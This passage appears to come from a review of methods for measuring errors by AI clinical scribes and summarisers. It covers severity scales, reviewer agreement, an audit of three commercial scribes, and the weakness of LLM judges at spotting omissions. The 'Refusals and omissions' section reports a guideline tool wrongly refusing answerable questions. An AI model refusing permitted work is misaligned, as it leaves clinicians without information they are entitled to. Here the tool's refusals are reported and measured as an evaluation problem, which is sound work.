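Reviewers need a written rule for telling negations from omissions. Leaving a patient's tiredness out of a note is an omission, but writing that the patient had no other symptoms is a negation. The negation is usually worse because a later reader will assume that somebody asked and the patient said no. Similarly, Asgari and colleagues considered negations the most concerning hallucinations because a reader without the conversation cannot tell which version is true.

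Classifying errors by type helps developers find remedies and helps reviewers know what to look for. A reviewer who searches the transcript for support will find none for a fabricated referral, but can miss a wrong cause, because the transcript supports both the chest pain and the stress.

Other schemes use longer lists. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* proposes seven categories, including false citations and faulty chains of reasoning, which suit question answering better than notes. One of its categories, harmful or unsafe recommendations, describes a consequence, while most of the others describe a kind of mistake. An outdated dose could therefore fall into two categories, so it is cleaner to record type and severity separately.

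*Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues, 2026) uses 14 failure modes for discharge summaries. Longer lists capture more detail but leave fewer errors in each category. Even in 450 notes, Asgari and colleagues found only 20 wrong causes. A list of any length should include an "other" category. In a case from Fox and colleagues, two scribes recorded a treatment as given although the clinician had retracted it aloud, and no published category fitted this error.

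### Severity scales

Researchers often do not assess how serious errors are. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites a review of 30 such studies, only one of which analysed the risk to patients.

Many hospital harm scales grade what happened to a patient. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) contrasts the World Health Organization's scale, which runs from no harm to death, with Dean and Barber's scale for medication errors, which scores the harm an error could cause and is used when the outcome is unknown. Tests before release need a scale of potential harm because no patient has yet been exposed to the output.

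The simplest method splits errors into major and minor, depending on whether they could change diagnosis or care. Clinicians are used to making that judgement, but the split puts a delayed blood test and a fatal overdose in the same group. Asgari and colleagues therefore also grade major errors on a five-level scale, and combine the grade with how often the error occurs. The lowest level covers brief minor injury or inconvenience to one patient, the fourth includes the death of a single patient, and the highest covers death or permanent life-changing incapacity in several patients.

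*Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes* adapts this scale by adding written examples for levels 1, 3 and 5 in each category. For treatment instructions, suggesting a saline rinse is level 1 and "stop your insulin" is level 5. The examples should make grading more consistent, but they also change the scale, because stopping one patient's insulin would not have reached the top level of the original. The levels are only a ranking and can't be added together, so an answer's overall score is that of its worst error. This score doesn't show how many errors an answer contains, so the framework also reports the number of risk categories present.

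Graders must also know what to assume about the person who reads the output. *CREOLA*, TORTUS's account of the framework, assumes the worst case, in which the clinician does not correct the note and others act on the error without question. The severity grade then doesn't depend on optimistic guesses about whether people will catch the error, but an absurd dose that anyone would notice gets the same grade as a plausible one. Bednarczyk and colleagues deal with this by scoring how often an error occurs, how severe it is and how easily a user could detect it, each on a five-point scale. Reviewers who applied the scheme to 36 generated summaries reached good agreement on severity and detectability. But the summaries covered only four patients, and reviewers looking for errors may overestimate what a busy doctor would notice.

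When graders disagree, the result depends on the rule for combining their grades. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested AI advice on questions that doctors had sent to specialists. It rated a potential harm as severe only if all three raters did, and otherwise lowered the rating by one level. This prevents one alarmed rater from making a harm count as severe, but it also lowers the count of severe errors. A hospital that worries more about missed dangers could use the highest of the three grades instead.

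### Frequent errors and serious errors

Allaf and Ozcan's audit shows how far a count of all hallucinations can differ from a count of serious ones. They asked five models their 100 orthodontic questions and sorted the errors by what a clinician might do because of them. They classed an invented treatment protocol as clinical because it could change a treatment decision. An invented appliance would mainly waste time and money, and an untraceable citation would make the answer harder to check. Of the 500 answers, 449 contained a hallucination, but only 65 (13%) contained a clinical one.

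| Model | Answers with any hallucination | Answers with a clinical hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 13% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 16% |

Allaf and Ozcan emphasise that the two measures rank the models differently, but only DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o swap places. It matters more that the gap between the best and worst models shrinks from 27 percentage points on the first measure to 6 on the second. On the second measure, no pair of models differs by more than chance could explain, although the audit was too small to rule out a real difference of 6 points.

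Citations account for much of the difference. Llama 3.3 gave about 11 citations per answer, and nearly half of them were missing from the databases. Claude Opus 4.5 gave 3 per answer, and 16% of them were missing. A model could therefore improve its overall score by citing less, without giving better advice.

The sevenfold gap is uncertain. Allaf and Ozcan decided themselves which errors counted as clinical, and no outside clinician graded the answers. When they tried six different ways of dividing the errors, the gap ranged from about twofold to eightfold. The questions with invented elements produced 60 of the 65 clinical hallucinations, partly because the coding rules allowed an invented protocol to count only on those questions. The audit is good evidence that the two counts can differ widely, but 13% is not a reliable estimate of how often these models give dangerous orthodontic advice.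 The other errors can also cause harm, because a reader cannot check an answer against a false citation.

### Refusals and omissions

A system that can abstain may fail to answer questions that its sources cover. AutoMedica, the maker of SmartGuideline, measured how often this happened when it tested the system against GPT-4o in the AI Airlock, a programme in which MHRA and manufacturers try out ways of evaluating AI devices. According to MHRA's workshop report, SmartGuideline gave no major hallucinations in 333 answers in the first test, and GPT-4o gave 6 in 80 (7.5%). But SmartGuideline said 35 times (10.5%) that it could not answer when its sources contained the information, which GPT-4o never did. MHRA's later report gives the same 35 refusals out of 413 answers, or 8.5%. Since 333 and 80 add up to 413, the later figure may include GPT-4o's answers by mistake.

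The trade-off shrank after AutoMedica added drug information and improved the system. In a second test with 436 answers from each system, SmartGuideline produced no hallucinations and 5 wrongful refusals, while GPT-4o produced 23 hallucinations and 3 refusals. Some of SmartGuideline's remaining refusals depended on wording. For example, it could list the signs that a patient with a venous leg ulcer needs a referral, but gave no answer when asked for the "referral criteria".

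MHRA's two reports treat refusals differently. The pilot report gives them the lowest severity score, on the grounds that a clinician who receives no information has nothing wrong to act on. Workshop participants argued that missing information can be as harmful as a hallucination, especially if clinicians do not know it is missing. Both views have some merit. A doctor who sees "insufficient information" knows to check the guideline, but an answer that leaves out a drug interaction looks complete. The SmartGuideline test counted only outright refusals as omissions, so its low omission rate does not show that the answers were complete.

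Wu and colleagues measured completeness more directly. For each case, specialists rated possible actions and the harm of wrongly taking or omitting each one. Omissions made up more than 80% of the AI systems' severe errors, though the automated grader probably inflated that share because it often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. The team also scored an imaginary adviser who recommends nothing, which could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, compared with 2.9% to 24.6% for the AI systems. The 37% figure overstates the harm of refusing to answer a doctor who has other sources and can use their own judgement, but it is a fair warning of the risk to a patient or an isolated clinic with nowhere else to ask.

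The same problem affects clinical notes. Two of Asgari and colleagues' best instructions each produced 25 notes. One set had 1 major hallucination and 10 major omissions, and the other had 2 major hallucinations and no major omissions. The first set would score better on a test that counted only hallucinations, even though it had 11 major errors in total and the second set had 2.

A system that refuses every question meets any limit on hallucinations. The acceptance criteria therefore also need a limit on wrongful refusals, measured as a share of the questions that the sources can answer. The test set should also include questions that the sources cannot answer, so that the system gets credit for refusing those. The hallucination rate should be a share of the answers given, not of the questions asked. If a system answers 10 out of 100 questions and gets one of them wrong, its rate is 1% per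 question, but a clinician who receives an answer has a 10% chance of getting a false one.

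## Reviewing outputs, and how the review standard changes the count

The number of errors reviewers find in a product's outputs depends on the product, but also on how they search, what they are instructed to ignore, and how they settle disagreements. In a controlled comparison by Fox and colleagues, changing only the instructions raised the share of notes found to have an error from 28% to 97%.

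### Running a review

Reviewers need a random sample of new cases of every kind the product will handle. For an AI scribe, testers should sample whole notes, because they cannot work out what share of notes contains an error from a collection of suspicious sentences. They also learn less from several notes of one consultation than from the same number of notes from different consultations, because a recording that causes an error once may cause one every time.

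Each reviewer should see the full note and the full transcript. In one of Fox and colleagues' checks, a doctor could not judge two of ten alleged omissions because most of the test pages showed only part of the note. A clinician's own note is a poor substitute for the transcript. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with their transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with averages of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Clinicians may have reasonably left out some of the missing facts for brevity, but a scribe's note that recorded those facts correctly would still differ from the clinician's.

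Reviewers should not know which product or version wrote a note, or whether a person wrote it. Garcia, Sidulova and Badano (2025), in *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare*, recommend this kind of blinding, along with randomisation and a structured form, because experts' beliefs and habits can bias their judgements. It also helps to include planted errors, to show how much a reviewer misses, and false alarms, to show how readily a reviewer accepts a mistaken claim that something is an error.

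Two reviewers should work separately and record their judgements before discussing them. A third person, often a senior clinician, then settles any disagreements. The testers should keep the original judgements, because the final labels cannot show how much the reviewers disagreed.

The written instructions have to cover borderline cases, such as whether a note may name a diagnosis that the doctor implied but never stated, whether an allergy is missing if it appears in the history but not in the allergy list, and what a reviewer should do when the recording is unclear. Official guidance does little to settle these cases. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of official documents on AI scribes, found that the documents require clinicians to verify the notes but differ on what verification should detect. In one document, clinicians are asked to confirm that the information is "true,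 accurate, and complete", and Manitoba's medical regulator tells doctors to "verify and validate" AI-generated content. Two careful reviewers could follow the same instruction, whichever of these it was, and reach different counts.

Reviewers also disagree when they give an overall quality score. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Walker and colleagues in which reviewers rated 220 emergency department notes twice on a nine-item quality scale. The correlation between the two ratings was only 0.07, so a note's score depended mostly on who rated it. In *AI-Assisted Clinical Documentation in Routine Danish General Practice*, agreement between blinded outside reviewers was also low, and the researchers advise caution in treating those reviews as support for their findings.

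### Measuring agreement

Suppose two reviewers each flag 15 of the same 1,000 sentences as errors, but only 5 sentences appear on both lists. They agree on 980 sentences (the 5 that both flagged and the 975 that neither did), so their raw agreement is 98%, even though they disagree on 20 of the 25 sentences that at least one of them flagged.

Agreement statistics correct for the matches that would occur by chance:

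coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two common statistics estimate chance agreement differently. For a yes-or-no judgement, Cohen's kappa uses

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

where a and b are the shares of items that the two reviewers flag. Here both are 0.015, so chance agreement is about 97% and kappa is 0.32. Gwet's AC1 uses

2q(1 − q)

where q is the average of a and b. This gives a chance agreement of about 3% and an AC1 of 0.98.

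The same judgements therefore look poor or nearly perfect, depending on the statistic. Kappa can be unduly low when errors are rare, because a few disagreements reduce it sharply, and AC1 was designed to avoid that. But in this example AC1 mostly reflects the 975 sentences that neither reviewer flagged. The four counts are the most informative thing to publish: 5 sentences flagged by both reviewers, 10 by the first only, 10 by the second only, and 975 by neither. Readers can then calculate either statistic and see that the reviewers agreed on only 5 of the 25 sentences that either flagged.

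The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many errors both reviewers missed. If all the flags are correct, the second reviewer found 5 of the first reviewer's 15 errors, or a third. If the second reviewer found a third of all errors, there are about 45, and the two reviewers found only 25 of them. This assumes that they search independently and that every error is equally easy to find. Plausible errors tend to fool both reviewers, so the true total is probably higher.

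Written criteria can improve agreement between reviewers. Fox and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.18 when two AI models graded the importance of consultation details without written criteria, and 0.66 in a second test with a written rubric. The second test used different models and a larger set of details, so the rubric may not explain the whole improvement. High agreement also does not prove that reviewers are right, since they may follow the same bad rule.

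### An audit of three commercial scribes

Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes in June and August 2026. Of these, 57 were recordings of British primary care doctors with actors as patients, and 45 were simulated American clinic visits. The team wrote the other 40 and planted details that scribes tend to mishandle in 30 of them. Scribe A received transcripts and produced two notes per consultation, while Scribes B and C received audio and produced one each. One consultation had a note from Scribe C only, so there were 565 notes in total.

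AI models did most of the reviewing. Claude Opus 5 read every note 12 times. In each of 11 passes it looked for one known type of error, such as a wrong dose, and in the last it looked for any other error. It flagged 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to examine further.

Two models, Claude Opus 5 again and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then reviewed each of the 5,898 candidates against the full note and transcript. Their instructions were to refute a candidate if they could defensibly do so, and to refute it when uncertain. Acceptable grounds included paraphrase, standard abbreviations, normal documentation conventions, justified clinical inference and lack of clinical importance. If the two models disagreed, a third, GPT-5.4, decided.

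The panel verified about one in ten candidates, 618 in total. They affected 177 of the 565 notes (31.3%, 95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). The largest group concerned allergies and medicines. One note listed nifedipine, a blood pressure drug that nobody had mentioned, instead of the ibuprofen a patient took for menstrual cramps. The second largest group consisted of invented names and sexes. When one patient's name was inaudible, the scribe called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy.

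The two reviewing models agreed on 86% of the candidates. Kappa was 0.44, and the published counts give an AC1 of about 0.82. The rule for settling disputes had a large effect on the count of findings:

| Rule | Verified candidates |
|---|---|
| Both models must accept the error | 423 (7%) |
| A third model settles disagreements | 618 (10%) |
| Either model may accept the error | 1,235 (21%) |

The 31.3% also depends on the mix of consultations. The rate was 43% of notes for the British recordings, 28% for the American visits, and 17% for the consultations the team wrote. Without the team's consultations, the overall rate would have been about 37%. The rates were 21% for Scribe A, 40% for Scribe B, and 42% for Scribe C. Fox and colleagues decline to rank the products, partly because Scribe A did not have to recognize speech.

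### What the clinicians' checks show

Two clinicians checked separate samples of the panel's work without knowing its verdicts. One of the authors, a doctor, upheld 20 of 21 verified errors, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 in the other sample. These results suggest that most of the 618 errors are real, but the samples are small, with 95% intervals of 77% to 99% and 76% to 100% respectively.

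The samples also included 13 candidates that the panel had rated as highly important but had declined to count. The clinicians judged all 13 to be genuine errors. The panel's standard may be much stricter than a clinician's, or clinicians may tend to accept any error that someone points out to them. In total, the clinicians accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw. The samples contained no deliberately false claims of error, so the checks cannot distinguish between these explanations.

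The first explanation would matter a great deal, because the panel rejected 1,697 candidates that it had rated highly important. If clinicians would accept most of those, the count of findings would be several times higher than 618. But thirteen examples are too few to estimate how many clinicians would accept, and some candidates describe the same underlying error.

### The same candidates under a different instruction

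To measure the effect of the instruction, Fox and colleagues sampled 115 whole notes, about a fifth of the total, containing 1,295 candidate errors. Claude Opus 5 reviewed these candidates again with the same evidence and settings but different instructions. It was now to act like an informal reviewer before sign-off and accept any error a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, even if it was minor, arguable or a matter of documentation practice.

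Fox and colleagues call the original instruction strict and the new one lenient, referring to how hard it is for a candidate to count as an error. More candidates therefore count as errors under the lenient instruction, which makes the scribes look worse.

| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidates verified | Notes with a verified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
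| Full panel | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The first and last rows give the cleanest comparison because only the instruction differs. Changing it moved 902 candidates from refuted to verified and none the other way. The lenient review verified all 134 errors that the full panel had verified, plus 889 more.

The count also depended on the model. Under the same strict instruction, GPT-5.5 flagged about twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5. Adding GPT-5.5 and a tiebreaker to Claude Opus 5 raised the share of verified candidates by only one percentage point, which could be due to chance. A panel of several models may therefore produce roughly the same result as its strictest model alone.

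The instruction affected some types of error more than others. For text under the wrong heading, the share of candidates that were verified rose from 4% to 89%. A reviewer can easily defend such text as harmless, but would probably still move it before signing. Across products, this share was 4.5 times as high for the worst as for the best under the strict instruction, but only 1.2 times as high under the lenient one, and Scribes B and C swapped places in the ranking.

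This helps to explain why published audits disagree about omissions. Omissions made up 23% of the errors in Fox and colleagues' audit, compared with 54% to 86% in three earlier audits they cite. The panel verified 6% of the candidates from its search for omissions and 25% of those from its search for fabrications. A model can check whether an invented drug appears in the transcript, but deciding whether a missing detail belonged in the note takes judgement. Omissions would have been the largest class of error if the panel had verified them at the same rate as fabrications. The earlier audits also used different products and consultations, so the review standard may not explain the whole gap.

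### Limits, and choosing a standard

No product in the audit had access to a patient record. A scribe connected to one would not need to guess a patient's name or sex and could legitimately convert "yesterday" into a date. Excluding the invented identities and dates lowers the share of notes with an error from 31.3% to 24.8%. A connected scribe's rate could be higher or lower than 24.8%, because a record might prevent other errors or introduce new ones.

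The consultations were recorded, simulated or written for research. The audit did not measure what a doctor would catch before signing, or compare the notes with notes written by people. Nobody examined the 7,780 candidates that the first importance filter removed, and the searches may have missed other errors. The panel ran only once, although its models' answers can vary. Fox and colleagues sell evaluation software, so they have an interest in showing that evaluation is difficult, but they used none of their own products and published their instructions and verdicts.

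They also stress that no external truth settles which of the two instructions is right. That is correct when the question is what the error rate is, but a company validating a scribe has a narrower question, which is how often a note contains a major error. Neither instruction fits that purpose well. Under the lenient one, the reviewer counts untidy headings together with dangerous errors, and under the strict one, the reviewer discards a possible error whenever they are unsure.

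A better instruction would ask reviewers to record first whether the source supports the statement (yes, no or unclear), and then to grade the severity. The company could count the unclear cases first as supported and then as unsupported, and show how much the result changes. Reviewers would still disagree about severity, but a single number would no longer combine several different judgements.

The count of omissions also depends on whether a fact must appear in a particular section of the note. A model re-read 40 omissions that the panel had refused to count and found the missing fact elsewhere in the note in 10 of them. The panel accepted a mention anywhere, but other annotation schemes require the fact to be in the right section. Requiring the right section is safer for an allergy, since a doctor who is about to prescribe may check only the allergy list. A mention anywhere is probably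 enough for a patient's occupation.

### Other evidence that standards change the rate

Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Literal Summarization*, found a similar effect in notes that a language model wrote from 100 consultation transcripts. Their first LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's output) counted any claim that the transcript did not state explicitly as a hallucination. The second accepted paraphrases, standard summary phrases and reasonable medical inferences. The average hallucination rate, apparently measured as a share of the claims in each note, was 35.2% with the first judge and 9.1% with the second. Human annotators found a rate of 10.4%.

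The first judge was too literal. It rejected "lisinopril" because the patient had used the brand name Zestril, and "postprandial" because the patient had said "after I eat". The second judge is harder to assess. It accepted a diagnosis of peptic ulcer disease that the doctor had not named. It also accepted the statement that the patient was "alert, in no acute distress", which nobody had said, and a suggestion to consider a specialist referral, which the doctor had not made.

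Such additions may be good medicine, but a later reader of the note would assume that the doctor had made the diagnosis and observed the patient's condition. Asgari and colleagues counted a similar inference, that a patient's chest pain was possibly related to stress, as a hallucination. Adding a diagnosis can also change a scribe's legal status. Fox and colleagues report that Australia's regulator treats a scribe as a medical device if it generates a diagnosis the clinician did not state, but not if it only transcribes.

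The comparison is also less controlled than Fox and colleagues', because the second judge had new instructions and could also look up medical terms and drug names. Its average was close to the human annotators', but Vachhani and colleagues do not report whether the judge and the annotators flagged the same claims. They work for a company that sells clinical documentation software, and the more permissive standard makes such products look better.

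Fox and colleagues cite another company's study, in which Bergman and colleagues compared AI notes with clinicians' notes for 385 consultations in five countries. An automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the AI notes, while clinicians working without its help found errors in 6.2% of the same notes. Probably the clinicians missed some real errors and the software flagged some details that did not matter, but we can't tell from the two percentages alone how much each contributed to the difference.

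A study by Bergman and colleagues suggests that asking more clinicians would not quickly settle the matter. Ten clinicians judged whether flagged documentation errors were genuine, and their AC1 was 0.24, only fair agreement. On a yes-or-no question, this means two clinicians gave the same answer at most about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for coin tosses. The near-unanimous verdicts in Fox and colleagues' checks are consistent with this, because the two clinicians in those checks never judged the same items.

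### What a validation report must disclose

Buyers increasingly have to ask for an error rate. NHS England requires organisations that adopt ambient scribes to obtain the supplier's rate of errors and omissions, but Fox and colleagues point out that it sets no standard for producing that rate. They also describe a supplier that advertised capturing 90.2% of the relevant information. Missing information had counted as a defect only if it was major or critical, which a buyer could not tell from the figure.

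For an error rate to be readable, the validation report should disclose:

- the product's version or test dates, its settings, and whether it received audio, a transcript or a patient record;
- where the cases came from, how the testers chose them, and the rate for each kind of case;
- the unit of counting and the number of units reviewed;
- the types of error that reviewers looked for, since a type that nobody looked for has an unknown rate, not a rate of zero;
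- the full review instructions, including the rules for inferences, repeated facts, unclear recordings and severity;
- who the reviewers were, who employed them, what they could see, and the exact version of any model that took part;
- the rule for settling disagreements, and the counts before anyone applied it;
- the number of planted errors that reviewers found and the number of false alarms they accepted;
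- the confidence interval, and whether it allows for several notes coming from the same consultation.

The report should also give the result of reviewing some of the same outputs again under a different reasonable instruction. This is cheap when models do the reviewing: the model calls for Fox and colleagues' main audit cost about $530, although playing the recordings to the scribes took much longer than those calls. The choice of instruction matters little if a product passes under both, but if it passes under only one, the company has to justify using that one to the people who will rely on the notes.

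## Measuring the error rate with software

In 2025, nurses at China Medical University Hospital in Taiwan began dictating their notes to an AI system, and within months it was producing 65,417 notes a month, too many for any team of reviewers to read. Software can grade that many outputs for a few cents each, but it also makes mistakes, and a validation that relies on it has to measure them.

### Checking each claim against a source

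Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models*, measured the Taiwanese system's hallucinations with RAGAS, an open-source evaluation library. For its factual-correctness measure, a language model splits a note into short claims and checks each one against a reference, here a human transcript of the dictation. The software then calculates

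precision = supported claims / all claims in the note

The hallucination rate, which is one minus the precision, averaged 2.51% across 327 notes. Each note counts equally in this average, regardless of its length. For example, if one note has 1 unsupported claim out of 2 and another has none out of 18, the average rate is 25%, although only 5% of all the claims are unsupported.

This check cannot detect omissions. A note that left out half of what the nurse said would score perfectly if the other half was accurate. The 2.51% figure also depends on how well GPT-4o graded notes it had written itself. Garcia and colleagues warn that model-based graders tend to favour outputs from the same model.

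A patient's record is much longer than a transcript, so a checker has to find the relevant parts first. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that splits both the summary and the record into statements. It retrieves up to 50 related facts from the record for each statement in the summary. A language model then classifies the statement as supported, not supported or not addressed by those facts. One AI-written summary gave worsening septic shock as the reason a patient was intubated. VeriFact marked this as unsupported because, according to the nursing notes, staff had intubated him for a procedure.

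To test the system, three clinicians labelled each of 13,290 statements about 100 patients, which took 1,618 hours. The final labels came from a majority vote, with further review of disputed cases. On AI-written summaries, VeriFact's best results matched those labels for 88.8% of single claims and 92.7% of whole sentences. Pairs of clinicians agreed on 88.5% of claims and 84.7% of sentences.

Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact is therefore better than the average clinician at this task. But the comparison favours the software, because they scored it against carefully settled labels and scored each clinician against another clinician, who could also be wrong. If clinicians make mistakes independently, two who agree 88.5% of the time are each right about 94% of the time, since 0.94 × 0.94 is about 0.88. The same calculation gives about 92% for sentences. By this estimate, VeriFact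 is about as good as one clinician on sentences and somewhat worse on claims.

High overall agreement is also little evidence that the clinicians agreed on errors, because most statements in the AI-written summaries were supported. Among claims that at least one clinician marked as unsupported, pairs of clinicians agreed only 34% of the time. When three clinicians split two to one, one of the three possible pairs agrees, or 33%, so the result suggests that they seldom rejected a claim unanimously. The reference standard is therefore weakest for unsupported claims, which are the ones a validation needs to count.

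Splitting text into claims can create errors too. One summary listed several tests, including an echocardiogram, and said they showed no sign of several conditions. From this, the software extracted the claim that the echocardiogram showed no orbital cellulitis, an infection around the eye that a heart scan cannot detect. VeriFact also treats the record as true, so a misdiagnosis that someone later corrected can still count as support for a claim.

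Planted errors give a more direct test of a checker, because the tester knows where they are. *CuraView* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) used software to insert errors into discharge summaries, for example by changing 81 mg of aspirin to 325 mg. On 1,103 sentences from 50 patients, its checker found 90.9% of the sentences that contradicted the record, and 76.5% of its flags were correct. The share of correct flags would fall in ordinary use if errors were rarer there, because the checker would have more correct sentences to flag by mistake. It might also find a smaller share of real errors, since they are often subtler than planted ones.

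### Grading a whole output

An LLM judge can also read the source and the whole output and return a verdict or a score. *Artificial Authority*, a review of LLM judges in healthcare, describes a study in which Croxford and colleagues had a judge rate summaries of patient records on a nine-item quality scale. The judge's scores agreed well with clinicians' scores (an intraclass correlation of 0.818, where 1 is perfect agreement). The judge took 22 seconds per summary, compared with about 10 minutes for the clinicians.

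This is good evidence that a judge can sort better summaries from worse ones, but weaker evidence about hallucinations, because a well-organised and thorough summary with one wrong dose can still get a high total score.

Judges also have biases that affect comparisons between products. According to Garcia and colleagues, they may prefer longer answers, or favour an answer because of its position when they compare two. Testers can check for length bias by adding harmless padding to some outputs and grading them again, and for position bias by swapping the order. They can reduce a judge model's preference for its own work by using a judge from a different developer.

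### Noticing what is missing

LLM judges are much worse at detecting omissions than false statements, as Fox and colleagues showed in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the companion paper to their scribe audit. They built pairs of notes that differed in a single fact. One note in each pair was complete when checked against a list of facts from the transcript. In the other, they removed a fact (298 pairs) or added or altered one (202 pairs).

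They then tested eight versions of a judge, which differed in whether the instructions mentioned completeness, whether the judge gave a verdict or a score, and whether it ran once or eight times. The main measure was how often the judge rated the flawed note below the complete version of the same note, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 50%. Across the eight versions, the results ranged from 79% to 94% for added or altered facts and from 50% to 63% for omissions.

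In practice there is no complete twin to compare with, so what matters is how many notes the judge flags. A useful judge flags many notes with omissions and few complete ones:

| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Complete notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One open question, yes or no, eight runs | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| One open question, scored, eight runs | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| List the facts, then check each separately | 24.6% | 2.7% |
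| List and check the facts in one prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The first two rows come from judges told to look for missing information. Different instructions and repeated runs mostly made the judge flag either more or fewer notes of both kinds. Fox and colleagues think this is because a judge can compare a false statement with the transcript, but an omission leaves no text to compare.

In the last two methods, a model first lists the facts in the transcript, and then the judge looks for each one in the note. Averaging the judge's answers can hide an omission, because one missing fact out of about 38 barely changes the average. Complete notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. On held-out data, flagging any note that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6% of the notes with omissions, while flagging notes whose average fell below a cut-off caught only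 7.6% at the same false-alarm rate.

Even the best method missed nearly two thirds of the notes with omissions. It caught only 4 of the 57 cases in which a fact was missing from its proper place but appeared elsewhere in the note, and the method that checks facts separately caught none. Separate checking also costs about $0.45 per note, compared with $0.046 for the single prompt. A score based on the share of listed facts present in a note is also poor at detecting hallucinations, because adding a false statement doesn't remove any true ones. A company that uses such a score needs another judge to look for hallucinations.

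Fox and colleagues also ran both methods on 261 notes from the commercial scribes in their audit. The single prompt flagged 85.1% of the notes with a verified omission, but also 44.2% of those with no verified error. Some of these false alarms were probably real omissions that the audit's strict standard had excluded. Even so, a cut-off set on artificial notes did not carry over to real ones.

The main results come from one family of judge models. A model from a second family did better on single notes but was still much weaker on omissions than on false statements. People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study of AI-drafted messages to patients in which doctors caught about a quarter to a third of planted errors, whether the errors were omissions or false statements.

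Some other systems that check for particular facts have had good results. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* uses a panel of language models to check whether listed facts appear in clinical summaries, and concludes that the panel can reliably replicate expert judgement. Checking for listed facts is easier than deciding without a list whether anything is missing.

### Benchmarks and planted premises

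A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, so software can easily grade models' answers and compare many models. MedQA, a well-known medical benchmark, uses multiple-choice questions from the American medical licensing exam. Choosing the right option is a different task from writing a note without inventing anything. Garcia and colleagues cite research by Yao and colleagues in which models that did well on such questions struggled with simulated clinical encounters.

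Testers can look for contamination, where a model's training text included the test questions, by changing the questions slightly. When Xia and colleagues did this with HumanEval, a programming benchmark, the scores of 51 models fell by 39.4% on average. Some of the altered problems may have been harder, so memorisation may not explain the whole drop. But a company that quotes a benchmark score should at least test its product on new questions of the same kind.

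Allaf and Ozcan's questions about invented dental products are a planted-premise test, in which the question contains something false. A tester might also ask a system to summarise a scan that is not in the patient's record. A safe answer points out the false premise.

Such tests cannot measure the error rate in ordinary use, but they are useful for finding a particular weakness and checking whether a new version still has it. They also need matching questions about real products and scans, or a system could pass by rejecting every premise.

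### Comparing an image with a reference

For reconstructed images, the closest equivalent to a transcript is a reference scan made from the full data. Testers can take a full scan, discard part of the data, have the AI system reconstruct the image from the rest, and subtract the result from the original. Using a single scan avoids differences caused by the patient moving between two scans.

The usual summary of the differences is the mean squared error, the average of the squared difference over all pixels. It can hide a hallucination. Suppose an image has 512 × 512 pixels and the AI invents a lesion of 10 × 10 pixels, each of which is wrong by 100 units. The mean squared error is

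100 × 100² / 512² ≈ 3.8

Faint noise across the whole image, with a typical size of 2 units, gives a mean squared error of 4. By this measure, the noisy image is slightly worse than the one with a false lesion. A better test is to have radiologists mark lesions in the reference image and the reconstruction without knowing which is which, then count the lesions that appear only in the reconstruction.

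The hallucination index, which Tivnan and colleagues proposed in 2024, is meant for generative methods that can produce a different image each time. The tester runs the reconstruction repeatedly and compares the resulting spread of images with a reference spread, made by adding noise to the true image. The index is the Hellinger distance between the two, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. For a single pixel whose values follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation s in both sets, it is

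H = √(1 − exp(−d² / 8s²))

where d is the difference between the two averages. If the reconstruction is off by one standard deviation, H is 0.34, and if it is off by four, H is 0.93. The index therefore penalises a method for being consistently wrong, which a single reconstruction cannot reveal. However, it requires the true image, so it is a laboratory measure. It also does not show whether a difference would change a diagnosis, so it cannot replace a count of major errors.

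### Correcting for an imperfect judge

In its AI Airlock programme, the MHRA examined Safe Summarisation, an NHS England tool for discharge summaries. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) concludes that an LLM judge is not enough as the only means of assurance, and that automated scores can support monitoring but cannot replace calibration by clinicians.

To calibrate a judge, clinicians label a sample of outputs that the judge has also graded. The judge's sensitivity is the share of notes with an error that it flags, and its specificity is the share of notes without one that it leaves alone. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows how these figures lead to a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. The notes that a judge flags are a mixture of real errors and false alarms:

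flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge flags 6% of a scribe's notes, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%. The corrected rate is 0.03 / 0.77, or 3.9% of notes. For every 1,000 notes, the figures are roughly:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
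|---|---|---|---|
| Notes with an error | 31 | 8 | 39 |
| Notes without an error | 29 | 932 | 961 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

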